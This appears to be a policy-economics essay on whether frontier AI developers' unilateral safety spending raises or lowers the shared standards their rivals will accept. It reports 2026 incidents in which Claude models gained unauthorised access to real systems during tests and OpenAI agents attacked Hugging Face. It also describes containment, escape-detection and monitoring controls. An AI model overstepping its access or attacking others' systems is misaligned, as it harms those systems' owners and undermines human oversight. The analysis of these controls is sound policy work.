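# How one AI developer's safety investments affect the negotiation of shared safety standards

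## What developers invest in and what a shared standard would bind

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, build the most capable AI models. Each decides for itself how much to spend on keeping those models from doing harm during training, testing and use. A developer makes a unilateral safety investment when it spends without a promise that its rivals will match it. The companies also negotiate, with one another and with governments, over shared standards, which are minimum levels of safety practice that several competing developers agree to meet. Developers often spend before they reach an agreement, and one developer's spending can change what its rivals are later willing to sign.

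Anthropic, for example, disclosed in July 2026 that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests, one of several breaches that came to light that month. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company then paused some tests, moved its riskiest internal test environments to stronger isolation, and built a detector that identifies a model's attempt to leave the environment and blocks the action before it runs. No rival had promised to take the same steps.

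On 29 September six companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia) signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine described its four layers: internal controls on frontier models, a team inside the company to check them, an outside auditor, and a committee of the board. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the signatories have since committed to have "minimum internal standards for internal controls" in place by 31 January 2027. That wording leaves open whether the six will share one minimum or each write their own. If they share one, Anthropic's rivals will have to decide how close to its present practice they are willing to go. Anthropic's spending could make them more willing, by showing that the work is feasible, or less willing, because Anthropic has already paid part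 of the cost.

### What the money and time buy

Secure evaluation means testing a model for dangerous abilities or behaviour in an environment built so that the test does no harm. This is difficult in cybersecurity because testers have to reduce the model's safeguards to find out what it can do, and they run such tests thousands of times. The main burden is extra care and delay. Anthropic now asks outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to check the environment for weaknesses beforehand, verify that it is isolated before every evaluation, and watch each run as it happens. It held back outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models until those practices were in place. Its post does not include cost figures for them.

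A developer can also invest in evaluation by hosting embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with lasting access comparable to an employee's. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported in October 2026 that six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, have Anthropic hardware, office space and access to internal systems.

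Six desks cost little, but secrecy is a larger concern because the facts that bear on a model's risks are often facts a competitor would like to have. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) cites details of computing power and training as examples of information the company cannot publish but will let evaluators see. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". What a developer gives up by making this investment therefore depends partly on what rivals would learn from it.

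Secure evaluation most directly benefits the owners of outside systems that a badly isolated test might reach. The developer also benefits because it learns before release what its model can do. Rivals probably gain something as well, because an evaluator that tightens its test environment for one client has little reason to loosen it for the next. This gain to rivals is a spillover, the part of one developer's safety investment that lowers rivals' costs or risks without their paying for it. Its size depends on which investments rivals can reuse.

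Containment, the second kind of investment, means technical limits on what a model can reach during training, testing and internal use. It takes engineers and slows research. Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, while its product teams stopped developing most new features. That work covered more than containment. The reassignment was also temporary, and most teams had met the criteria for returning to their old work by early summer. Fortune (2026) reported that it began in April, so the July breaches cannot have prompted it.

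OpenAI has described the burden of its safety measures mainly as lost time. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on the latest models OpenAI meant to release, and "great cost and delays to frontier research" from the new security requirements. According to *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI delayed its largest planned training run for longer, until 28 August. Neither company gives a dollar figure for these delays in the posts that announce them. The lost weeks may matter more than the money to a firm racing its competitors.

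Much of the benefit of containment goes to the developer that pays for it. Limits on access make it harder for a model to escape or for a thief to break in. Anthropic's programme cut the number of accounts with standing access to customer data or to model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A developer would invest in some of this even if it had no rivals. Containment also protects customers' data, and it benefits the public because a contained model cannot damage anything outside.

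In monitoring, people or software watch what models do to notice and stop harmful actions. In OpenAI's system, detectors run continuously and pass suspicious cases to more expensive automated investigators. When the system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they don't, the rule is to pause the activity.

OpenAI estimates that its safety monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. A developer with a fixed supply of chips could then do about a sixth less of that work (1/1.2 ≈ 0.83), though the reduction would not extend to everything OpenAI does. The overhead varies a good deal between workloads, and a spokesperson described it as overhead for internal research, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

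Anthropic built a similar tool at about the same time. It told Axios that it had paused some training partly to get real-time monitoring in place (*Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026). A rule requiring what both companies already do would add little to their costs but could be very expensive for a developer without such a system.

Monitoring makes a model less likely to do something harmful on a customer's behalf, but OpenAI warns that its checks will sometimes slow or stop legitimate work. Monitoring also gives the developer early warning of faults and lowers the chance of a serious accident, which benefits the public and rival developers even though they pay nothing for it.

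### Why an accident at one laboratory costs the others

The plainest way one developer's safety failures can affect other developers is through direct damage. In July a group of OpenAI's agents, AI programs that carry out long tasks on their own, attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and data for much of the AI field. The economic damage was small. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a more capable group with similar faults might, in 6 to 12 months, take over the internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers, at a cost of perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars. This is his worry rather than a measured forecast. But smaller attacks could also affect other developers, because they depend on the same networks and suppliers. Anthropic already counts other companies' models among the possible means of attack on its own systems.

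Regulation is another route. Infosecurity Magazine noted that the accord's language on models that access systems in unintended ways followed disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. Google, xAI and Nvidia signed the same language. The accord creates no legal duty, but its signatories accepted that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense. A law written after one company's accident would be unlikely to apply only to that company.

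Lost trust works in a similar way, at least in principle. Customers and voters can't inspect a laboratory's containment, and may judge all laboratories by the worst news about any of them. There is less evidence for this, and an accident that embarrasses one firm can also send its customers to a competitor. Amodei thinks every frontier developer should act as if the Hugging Face attack had happened to it. When the shared harm from an accident outweighs the customers that competitors gain, each developer benefits from the others' safety and would give up something to get it, though it would prefer that the others make the sacrifice.

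### The terms of the bargain

Suppose developers are negotiating a shared rule on monitoring. Each has an acceptable range, the set of shared standards it prefers to having no agreement. For instance, a developer might accept any rule that increases the computing needed for the work it covers by up to 10%, and reject anything above that. The limit depends on the no-agreement outcome, which is what each developer does and gets if the negotiation fails. Without an agreement, OpenAI might keep using chips for monitoring, while a rival without monitoring kept its chips free for research. No developer has a reason to sign terms worse than its no-agreement outcome, so that outcome sets its bargaining position. A unilateral investment changes the no-agreement outcome for the investor and every other developer before the talks begin.

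Developers can also make a conditional commitment, a promise to meet a level of safety only if named rivals meet it too. For example, Google could promise to monitor all its training runs once OpenAI and Anthropic both do so. Such a promise protects a developer from having to bear the burden alone. In February 2026 Anthropic withdrew its pledge to halt development if its models outpaced its safety procedures. *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026) quoted the company's explanation that if one developer paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". By contrast, Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators without waiting for other developers, and called on governments to require the same of other frontier companies.

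Such a requirement would be a common rule that binds every competing developer. A developer that has invested in safety has a reason to want one, because it has already paid much of the cost of complying. Grande (2026) reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules* that in late November 2026 the leaders of both companies called for stricter rules and pointed to their own voluntary pauses.

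Free-riding is benefiting from the risk reduction that others pay for while contributing less. A developer can free-ride by never joining a standard, or by joining only when the others have bargained it down to a level that costs almost nothing. A developer that stays out is free-riding only if it spends less on safety than the others and benefits from what they do. Ten AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral, signed the "Paris call for AI safety and security", and BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* noted that Google and Meta had not. Either could still be spending as much on safety as the signatories.

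Defection means openly or secretly breaking a standard that one has agreed to. For example, a signatory defects if it switches off the required monitoring on a large training run to free up computing power and then reports that the monitoring was on.

Free-riding and defection require different remedies, though people often call both cheating. A free-rider stays out of the agreement, so it has broken no promise. Its absence is usually public, and the others can offer it easier terms or ask a government for a common rule. When a member secretly breaks the agreement, the others first have to discover the breach. Embedded evaluators may help a great deal with that, but they do nothing about a company that never lets them in.

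### Safety practice and speed

A standard on safety practice governs how developers do their work, for example whether they isolate a test environment. A limit on speed governs how fast they may make their models more capable. Much of the argument of 2026 has been about speed. More than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" (summarised in The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*). They urged the US government to support tools for deliberately controlling the pace of automated AI development, arguing that every company is under pressure not to slow down alone. Many of them don't want a pause now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many signatories, told Fortune (2026) that the companies want the option of slowing down later. Amodei's plan lists "common safety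 standards" and limits on the rate of progress as separate things to agree on.

Monitoring rules and speed limits are separate for good reasons. A monitoring rule takes some computing power and time but leaves developers free to compete on what their models can do. A speed limit restricts that competition, which is much more to ask of a company that expects to win. It is also legally riskier. Felstead (2026) warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that US antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, might prevent a coordinated pause.

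A strict enough safety standard also slows any developer that hasn't yet met it. OpenAI's work on containment, for example, stopped some of its training for two weeks. *Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier proposal, deliberately combines safety standards with limits on development. In one version, developers agree collectively to pause if tests find dangerous capabilities, and to resume only after meeting certain safety thresholds. Even so, a company's refusal to slow down is weak evidence about what safety practice it would accept. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to halt development, and in April it began moving engineers to security work.

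There are three positions on how unilateral investment affects a shared standard. The hopeful one, summed up in Amodei's phrase "race to the top", is that a developer which invests first raises the standard its rivals will accept, because it proves the practice workable and makes safety something they have to compete on. The opposite view is that investing first weakens the bargain, because rivals get part of the added safety without signing anything and the investor has already given away what it could have offered in exchange. Others think that voluntary spending has little effect on rivals in either direction and that only a common rule changes much. Gordon LaForge and Robert C. Orr take a view close to this in a commentary summarised in PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026), arguing that governments should make access to their markets conditional on safety requirements.

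## How an investment moves the standards a rival will accept: a worked example

This example shows how far one developer's safety investment can move the range of standards its rival will accept. Developer L may lead by investing first, and developer R is its rival. The numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic simple.

### The range before anyone invests

Each developer picks a safety level, a single number that stands for its secure evaluation, containment and monitoring together. Its payoff is:

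own level + other's level − (own level)²/2

The two levels count equally because an accident at either company hurts both. The squared term is the developer's own cost, which rises faster at higher levels. Level 1 costs 0.5 and level 2 costs 2. *Leadership in Climate Change Mitigation* (Schwerhoff, Kornek and colleagues, 2017) uses a more general version of this formula to study how countries react when one of them cuts emissions first.

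Suppose there is no agreement. Each extra unit of safety is worth 1 to the developer that provides it, and at level q the next small step costs q per unit. So each developer stops at level 1, whatever the other does, and gets 1 + 1 − 0.5 = 1.5.

If both developers adopt a common standard s, each gets 2s − s²/2. That is highest at s = 2, where each gets 2. They can do better together because a common standard makes each developer match the other's extra effort.

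The acceptable range follows from rewriting 2s − s²/2 as 2 − (s − 2)²/2. Let d be what a developer gets with no agreement. It accepts a standard s if

2 − (s − 2)²/2 ≥ d

which means that s can be at most √(4 − 2d) away from 2. With d = 1.5 that distance is 1, so both developers accept anything from 1 to 3. A standard of 1 only describes what they already do, and a standard of 3 costs so much that it is no better than having none.

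Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) starts from a range like this one. Each side would accept any point in the range rather than walk away, so they bargain over which one they get. In the example, anything that raises d narrows the range. At d = 2 the range contains only one standard, and above that it is empty.

### L invests and asks for nothing

Now L commits to a level of 1.5 and will keep it whatever R does. R still does best by choosing 1 for itself, but it now gets 1 + 1.5 − 0.5 = 2, as much as the best common standard could give it. The only common standard R will accept is a level of 2, and it gains nothing by signing even that. R's acceptable range narrows gradually as L's commitment rises. With L at 1.25, R accepts levels from about 1.29 to 2.71. With L at 1.6, R would get 2.1 without an agreement and would refuse every common standard.

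R keeps its own safety spending at 1 throughout and free-rides on the extra half unit that L provides.

L's own payoff without an agreement falls to 1.5 + 1 − 1.125 = 1.375, so the range of standards it will accept widens to about 0.88 to 3.12. The part of that range below 1.5 matters only if signing would release L from its commitment. Bargaining strength shifts to R, because L will now accept a wider range of standards while R has become harder to satisfy.

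This is easiest to see if the two can agree on unequal levels. Suppose R proposes that L go to 2 while R goes only to 1.5. R would get 2.375, well above the 2 it gets without an agreement. L would get 1.5, more than the 1.375 it gets without one, so L has a reason to accept. Before it invested, L would have gained nothing from the same terms. Related effects appear in fuller models of climate talks, in Beccherle and Tirole's *Regional Initiatives and the Cost of Delaying Binding Climate Change Agreements* (2010) and Harstad's *On International Cooperation* (2024).

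This is consistent with Schelling's best-known point, that a negotiator can gain power by binding itself. In his example, a buyer who values a house at $20,000 makes an enforceable bet that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. The seller can then take $16,000 or lose the sale. L's commitment differs from the buyer's because L will provide something R wants whether or not R gives anything in return, while the buyer has committed to withhold something the seller wants.

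Within the example, L shouldn't move from 1 to 1.5 alone, since doing so lowers its payoff by 0.125. A real developer may have reasons the payoff leaves out, such as protecting its model weights from theft or believing that the work is right.

The investment also raises total safety even if it prevents an agreement. With L at 1.6 and R at 1, the total is 2.6, compared with 2 if nobody had invested. An agreement at 2 would have brought it to 4. Holding back to protect the talks gives the same expected total as investing if the chance of agreement is 30% (0.3 × 4 + 0.7 × 2 = 2.6). If the chance is lower and L cares about total safety, investing at 1.6 is the better choice.

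### L invests only if R matches it

L could instead commit to adopting the standard only if R does, and otherwise to staying at 1 or returning to 1. R could then no longer count on L's extra half unit if the talks fail, so R's no-agreement payoff would be 1.5 again and it would accept anything from 1 to 3. Anthropic's stated reason for dropping its pledge to halt development fits this reasoning.

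A conditional commitment combines a threat and a promise. L's threat to stay at 1 if R refuses is credible without further support, provided L hasn't yet spent the money, because L would choose 1 anyway. Schelling treats such a threat as simply telling the other side one's own incentives. L's promise is harder to believe because, once R has gone to 2, L would get a payoff of 2 by keeping its word and 2.5 by dropping back to 1. R has to trust L to keep the promise or have some way to check.

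A further difficulty arises if both developers set conditions. If L and R each promise to match the other, they can keep their promises at level 2 or by staying at level 1 forever, so someone still has to propose a level and a date. *Conditional strategy equilibrium* (2021) traces the study of conditional commitments in games to a 1971 book by Howard, in which only one player at a time could condition its choice on the other's.

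Some experimental evidence supports conditional offers. *Climate Leadership by Conditional Commitments* (Helland, Hovi and Sælen, 2018) found that a leader's conditional promise could raise both followers' contributions and the group's total if the promise was credible and carrying it out made a substantial difference to followers' welfare. Both effects were significant only when the leader didn't take a disproportionate share of the gains. L and R meet this last condition because they share the benefits of safety equally. If a developer's proposed standard happened to suit its own products, rivals might be less willing to accept it.

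Evidence from actual climate politics is less encouraging. Aklin, Buntaine and Mildenberger (2023), in *Conditionality and the Politics of Climate Change*, concluded that countries' conditional pledges are more consistent with seeking support at home than with seeking more ambitious deals abroad. A company's conditional promise could likewise be aimed mainly at its own staff and investors.

### When L can credibly threaten to withdraw

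The hardest case for L is attaching a condition after it has already invested. It tells R, "Sign, or we go back to 1." R should believe this only if L would be better off going back once R had refused. Schelling applies the same test to any threat that would hurt both sides. Such a threat has already failed by the time the threatener has to carry it out, so the threatener must show that it would still have a reason to follow through.

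L has such a reason only if it can still avoid enough of its cost. Going from 1 to 1.5 raised L's cost by 0.625 (from 0.5 to 1.125) and brought L 0.5 in safety. If the whole 0.625 is a running expense, L saves it by going back and gains 0.125 overall. If L has already spent the money and can't recover it, going back saves nothing and loses 0.5. So if L must either keep or drop the whole extra half unit, its threat is credible only when going back would save more than 80% of the extra cost (0.5/0.625).

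A developer's threat to cut back is partly credible if it can cut back by degrees. Suppose L can recover 80% of the cost of any level it gives up. It would then do best to cut back to 1.25, because any further cut would lose more in safety than it saved in cost. R would foresee this and accept standards from about 1.29 to 2.71, a range wider than the single level 2 but narrower than 1 to 3.

By this test, the three kinds of investment give a developer different amounts of leverage. OpenAI's monitoring uses computing power for as long as it runs, so switching it off would free chips immediately. Anthropic has mostly finished isolating its riskiest test environments. Removing that isolation would save little and expose Anthropic to the accidents that led it to do the work, so a threat to remove it would be hard to believe.

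Schelling describes several ways to make a weak threat more credible. One is for a negotiator to stake its reputation on carrying the threat out, which works best when the terms are public and it has other negotiations to protect. L might say openly that it will give no rival safety work for free, so that giving way to R would weaken its position with everyone else. But publicly removing safeguards would damage L's reputation with customers and governments.

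L can also contract with a third party. For example, it could rent the chips for its extra monitoring on a lease that ends on a fixed date unless R has signed. L would then have to act to keep the monitoring rather than to remove it.

L can also split one large threat into small ones. Schelling's example is foreign aid. A recipient may not believe a donor that threatens to end all aid, because ending it would hurt both sides. But a donor that makes a small cut for each small misuse of funds can prove its willingness to act with little harm to itself. Similarly, L could add safety in stages and hold back each new stage until R had matched the one before. A threat to withhold a stage L hasn't built is also easier to believe than a threat to dismantle one it has.

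### L's work makes safety cheaper for R

So far L's investment has helped R only by reducing the risk of accidents. It could also lower R's costs, for instance if L published a monitoring tool that R could run on its own models. Suppose L commits unconditionally to a level of 1.5 and its work cuts R's cost by a fifth, from 0.5 to 0.4 times the square of R's level.

R now chooses 1.25 by itself, with no agreement, because safety is cheaper. Its no-agreement payoff is 1.25 + 1.5 − 0.625 = 2.125, higher than before. On that account alone R should be even harder to persuade. But the common standard has become cheaper too, and this effect is larger. R accepts s if

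2s − 0.4s² ≥ 2.125

which holds from about 1.53 to 3.47. L gains from R's higher level as well. Its no-agreement payoff rises to 1.625, and its range is about 1.13 to 2.87. Both developers therefore accept anything from about 1.53 to 2.87, where without the cost saving they had only the single level 2.

Even with its costs a fifth lower, R would again accept no shared standard if L raised its own level above 1.875. L would keep more leverage by sharing the tool only with a rival that signs, because R's no-agreement payoff would stay at 2. R would then accept standards from about 1.38 to 3.62. But if the talks failed, R would stay at level 1 instead of the 1.25 it could reach with the tool.

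### R gains when L slows itself down

Safety work can also put a developer at a disadvantage to a rival that does less of it. Suppose that for each unit of difference between two developers' safety levels, the one with the lower level gains an extra 0.2 and the one with the higher level loses 0.2. Schwerhoff and colleagues describe a similar effect in climate policy, where polluting production moves from a country with strict rules to countries with looser ones.

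Both developers now start at a lower safety level, 0.8, because each unit of safety weakens their competitive position. Without an agreement, each gets 1.28. Under a common standard their safety levels are equal, so neither gains a competitive advantage, and both accept any standard from 0.8 to 3.2. This range is wider than the original 1 to 3 because competition leaves both developers worse off without an agreement, which makes an agreement more attractive.

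But the range of standards R will accept also closes sooner. Each unit of safety that L adds on its own now raises R's no-agreement payoff by 1.2, because R gets both the added safety and a lead. When L reaches 1.4, R gets 2 with no agreement and accepts only the standard of 2, and beyond 1.4 R accepts no standard.

If customers instead rewarded the safer developer with an extra 0.2 per unit, both developers would start at 1.2. With L at 1.5, R would accept any standard from 1.6 to 2.4, which is still a narrower range than the 1.2 to 2.8 it began with. Rewarding safety leads both developers to invest more without an agreement, but in this example L's extra investment still makes it harder to get R to sign one.

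| Case | Levels if talks fail (L, R) | R's payoff if talks fail | R accepts | L accepts | Both accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody invests first | 1, 1 | 1.5 | 1 to 3 | 1 to 3 | 1 to 3 |
| L commits to 1.5 unconditionally | 1.5, 1 | 2 | only 2 | 0.88 to 3.12 | only 2 |
| L invests only if R matches | 1, 1 | 1.5 | 1 to 3 | 1 to 3 | 1 to 3 |
| L commits to 1.5 and cuts R's cost by a fifth | 1.5, 1.25 | 2.125 | 1.53 to 3.47 | 1.13 to 2.87 | 1.53 to 2.87 |
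| Laxer developer gains 0.2 per unit; nobody invests first | 0.8, 0.8 | 1.28 | 0.8 to 3.2 | 0.8 to 3.2 | 0.8 to 3.2 |
| Laxer developer gains 0.2 per unit; L commits to 1.4 | 1.4, 0.8 | 2 | only 2 | 0.66 to 3.34 | only 2 |

### What the example leaves out

The cases isolate three channels: R's free share of L's safety, the saving in R's costs, and the competitive gain from being laxer. Schwerhoff and colleagues count nine channels in climate policy, three that lead followers to do less and six that lead them to do more. They think the encouraging channels may well outweigh the discouraging ones, but note that most of the effects are hard to quantify. The example has counterparts for two of the discouraging channels and only one of the encouraging ones, so it probably makes investing first look worse than it is.

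The example leaves out several channels that involve uncertainty. It assumes that L and R know each other's costs and agree on what safety is worth, but R may be unsure how expensive monitoring is until L has tried it, or may suspect that L knows more about the danger. Brandt (2013) showed that when countries have private information about the harm they face, a credible unilateral cut can signal that the harm is high, and others then cut more. If L's investment persuaded R that each unit of safety was worth 1.2 to it instead of 1, R would accept about 1.55 to 3.25, even with L fixed at 1.5, so a change in R's beliefs can affect which standards it accepts as much as a cheaper tool can.

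The example also treats the tenth unit of total safety as worth as much as the first. If each further unit is worth less as the total grows, R will cut its own level when L raises L's, which is the form of free-riding that economists usually study. In the general formula of Schwerhoff and colleagues, the size of the cut depends on how fast the value of a further unit falls compared with how fast its cost rises. If the value falls a quarter as fast, R cuts 0.2 units for each unit L adds. The squared cost term already includes a different kind of diminishing return, in which each further step costs a developer more. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) sketches a comparable assumption for spending on AI safety research.

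The example also leaves out cheating. Under a standard of 2, R could secretly drop to 1 and raise its payoff from 2 to 2.5. L's payoff would then be 1, less than the 1.5 it had before negotiations. If L expects that, it won't sign, even though the standard lies well inside both ranges.

Adding more developers makes free-riding much more tempting. Suppose there are four, and the signatories choose the level that is best for them as a group, which in this example equals the number of signatories. If three have signed at level 3, the fourth gets 9.5 by staying out at level 1 and only 8 by joining a standard of 4. Harstad reports the same result for climate agreements, where at most three countries join if payoffs have this general form. There are more than three frontier developers, so the two-company case understates the temptation to free-ride.

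L and R also choose only once. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two AI firms that choose their speed at every date while the level of capability society can safely handle rises at a steady rate. In that model, the firms are more likely to hold back when safety progresses faster or when they give more weight to the future. This suggests that if L's early investment speeds up safety research for everyone, it may make restraint easier to sustain later, a benefit the one-shot example can't show.

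Finally, the example leaves out government. A regulator could impose a standard of 2 on both developers whether or not they accepted it. Even expecting a rule would change the bargaining. If both developers were sure that failed talks would bring a rule of 3, R would expect a payoff of 1.5 from failure, however much L had already invested, so it would again accept any standard from 1 to 3.

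## The case that one developer's investment raises the shared standard

In the two-developer example, L's early investment made R harder to satisfy unless it also lowered R's costs or changed R's beliefs. People who favour investing first think a leader can change its rivals' costs, beliefs and incentives a great deal. Anthropic built its "race to the top" strategy on that idea. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, defines this strategy as showing by example that responsible practices are possible and using "market-like forces" to bring the rest of the industry along. He denies that it means rushing to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI.

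### What Anthropic hoped for in 2023 and what it claims now

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It consisted of if-then commitments, such as a commitment to put stricter safeguards in place if a model became able to help someone make a biological weapon. According to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), the company hoped that other developers would announce similar policies, which might become voluntary industry standards or shape new laws. It also hoped that evidence that a model had crossed one of the policy's thresholds would persuade other companies and governments to act.

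By February 2026 Anthropic thought the first hope had largely come true. It pointed to the broadly similar frameworks that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted, and to laws in California, New York and the European Union. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* also describes company frameworks as a foundation for those laws.

The thresholds persuaded fewer people, because Anthropic often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed one and so had little evidence of danger to alarm its rivals with. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer use those tests to argue that the risk is low, but passing them is poor evidence that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a longer laboratory trial, which gave ambiguous results, and such trials take so long that developers have released stronger models before the trials end.

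Amodei still holds the theory in late 2026, though he now asks for legislation as well. He concedes that a company does more to raise its rivals' standards when it is ahead of them, but that staying ahead speeds up the whole field. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic therefore draws its rivals into a race towards superintelligence as well as one towards better safety practice, and that this is a bad trade if even Anthropic's practice is inadequate. The objection is mainly about total risk, since a leader could raise the standard its rivals will accept and still leave everyone less time to meet it.

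### Showing that a practice works and what it costs

A rival may reject a standard because it doubts that anyone can meet it. Anthropic's best counterexample is its ASL-3 safeguards, which are mainly meant to stop people with modest resources and expertise from using a model to make chemical or biological weapons. To meet its own requirement, Anthropic developed classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous material. It switched the safeguards on in May 2025 and reports that it managed this alone and "at reasonable costs". Some other companies have since added similar classifiers. A developer negotiating over such a rule today can't easily claim that the rule is unworkable.

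"Reasonable" is vague, however, and what is reasonable for Anthropic may not be for a poorer rival. OpenAI's estimate that monitoring adds roughly 20% to computing needs is more useful in a negotiation. A developer that would accept an increase of at most 10% can see that this is too much and look for a form of monitoring that needs less computing.

Other developers also learn from a leader's failures. Anthropic concluded that some of the safeguards it had planned for more capable models might be impossible without collective action. It cited a RAND report which judged that security against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible". Rivals can cite that judgment against anyone who proposes a strict standard. In *Version 3.0*, Anthropic tries to limit the damage by separating what it plans to do whatever others do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Some observers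 drew a harsher lesson because Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause at the same time. A commentary titled *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* asked why anyone else should make the commitment if Anthropic can't.

### Spending as a signal of danger

L may know something about the danger that R doesn't. But R can't just take L's word for it, because L would gain from R's extra safety whether or not the danger was real. *Unilateral actions as signals of high damage costs* (Brandt and Nannerup, 2013) shows when a costly action can make such a claim credible.

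In this model, each country knows whether pollution harms it a lot or a little, while the others know only the odds. A country chooses its emissions, the others observe them and revise their beliefs, and then all of them negotiate a treaty. The assumption is that everyone accepts stricter targets as the negotiators become more convinced that the country faces serious harm. The country gains from being believed, even though its own target also tightens, so a country that faces little harm is tempted to exaggerate. The others should take an early cut as evidence of serious harm only if it is so deep that a country facing little harm would not have made it even to be believed.

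In the two-developer example, suppose L has tested its models and knows whether each unit of safety is worth 1 to it (low danger) or 1.5 (high danger). Before the talks, L would choose level 1 if the danger is low and level 1.5 if it is high. If R becomes convinced the danger is high, it will agree to provide half a unit more safety. For simplicity, the example leaves out L's own commitments under the agreement.

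If the danger is low and L goes to 1.5 as a bluff, it loses 0.125 beforehand but gains 0.5 from R's extra half unit, so bluffing is worthwhile. R should therefore learn nothing from seeing L at 1.5, even though an honest L would choose that level. Bluffing at level 2 would lose L 0.5, which cancels the gain. An L that knows the danger is high loses only 0.125 by going from 1.5 to 2, and gains 0.75. So R can believe L once it goes slightly above 2. L has to do more than it thinks worthwhile for its own sake, but Brandt and Nannerup show that it should do only enough more to rule out a bluff.

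If the signal works, rivals do more because the leader did more, and total safety rises. Brandt and Nannerup contrast this with an earlier result by Hoel (1992), in which one country's unilateral emissions cut leads the others to cut less. The difference comes from private information. If rivals can learn nothing from the leader's spending, they can free-ride on it.

Frontier developers may learn little from one another's safety investments. A rival whose models are about as capable as Anthropic's can run similar tests, and everyone saw some of the danger in the July 2026 breaches. The investments are probably a more useful signal to governments and to developers a generation behind. Investments that a developer would make for its own protection, such as securing its model weights, are weak signals. Giving up revenue or a lead over competitors is more convincing, and Amodei says Anthropic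 has done so at many points.

It is hard for one investment to show both that a standard is affordable and that the leader is worried, because the first requires low spending and the second requires high spending. Anthropic's classifiers may have shown that a standard is affordable. Its decision to hold back outside cyber tests until they were safer is more likely to have shown that it was worried.

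Rivals can send signals too. In an earlier draft of the paper, Brandt and Nannerup suggested that the United States' reluctance to accept any climate target might have signalled that cutting emissions was unusually expensive for it. Similarly, a developer that delays monitoring could be trying to convince the others that it deserves easier terms.

### Pressure from recruits, customers and insurers

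A rival that learns nothing from the leader may still follow it to avoid losing people or business. Amodei's most detailed evidence comes from hiring. Many people joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and he asks each of them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few do so, he writes, those companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in the practice. He has sometimes seen customers and the media have a similar effect.

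This account comes from an interested party and doesn't name the practices or the companies. It is still believable, because experienced AI researchers are scarce and rivals want them badly. But thezvi cautions that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may cite a practice that had little to do with their decision. Rivals would then overestimate how much recruits care about such practices.

Recruits and customers also reward safety measures they can see. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reported that after Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators in September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would adopt them too. That is what a race to the top should look like. But it is easier for a rival to match an announcement than the practice behind it, and thezvi judges that the laboratories have not given evaluators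 the full employee-like access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property.

Liability could add pressure on rivals through courts and insurers. Amodei wants AI companies to remain responsible for the harm they cause when they fail to take reasonable care. If one developer has run real-time monitoring for a year, a rival that caused an accident without it would find it harder to persuade a court that monitoring was unreasonable to expect. An insurer could charge that rival more even before an accident. This is plausible, but it depends on courts and insurers knowing what the leading developer does.

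Investors could push developers toward more safety or less. They lose money if an accident leads to lawsuits or a halt in training, but they also reward growth. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) argues that a race for market share and investors' cash is likely to lead to the worst outcomes, and he notes that Anthropic is itself preparing to sell shares to the public.

Such pressure may raise safety levels without making R more willing to sign a standard, as in the earlier case of customers who reward safety.

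### What happens when someone goes first in the laboratory

Economists have tested leading by example in games where players can contribute to a common pot. In a 2007 version by Güth and colleagues, four players each receive 25 tokens per round for 16 rounds. Each token contributed returns 0.4 tokens to each of the four players, so the group gains 0.6 and the contributor loses 0.6. If everyone contributes everything, each player ends the round with 40 tokens, but a player who cares only about money contributes nothing. In groups with a leader, one player contributes first and the other three see the amount before they choose.

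Moxnes and van der Heijden (2003) ran a reversed game with groups of three over ten rounds. Players could invest in something that damaged the others, so a leader set a good example by holding back. This is closer to the position of AI developers, who may harm one another by being careless.

Both teams found that a leader improved the outcome, although several later experiments could not confirm it. In *Leading-by-example*, Eisenkopf and Kölpin (2023) pooled the original data from 14 experiments with randomly chosen leaders. On average, players gave 38% of their tokens without a leader and 51% with one. Using the 11 experiments that tested groups both with and without a leader (369 groups), they estimated that a leader raised contributions by about 11 percentage points, after adjusting for differences in design.

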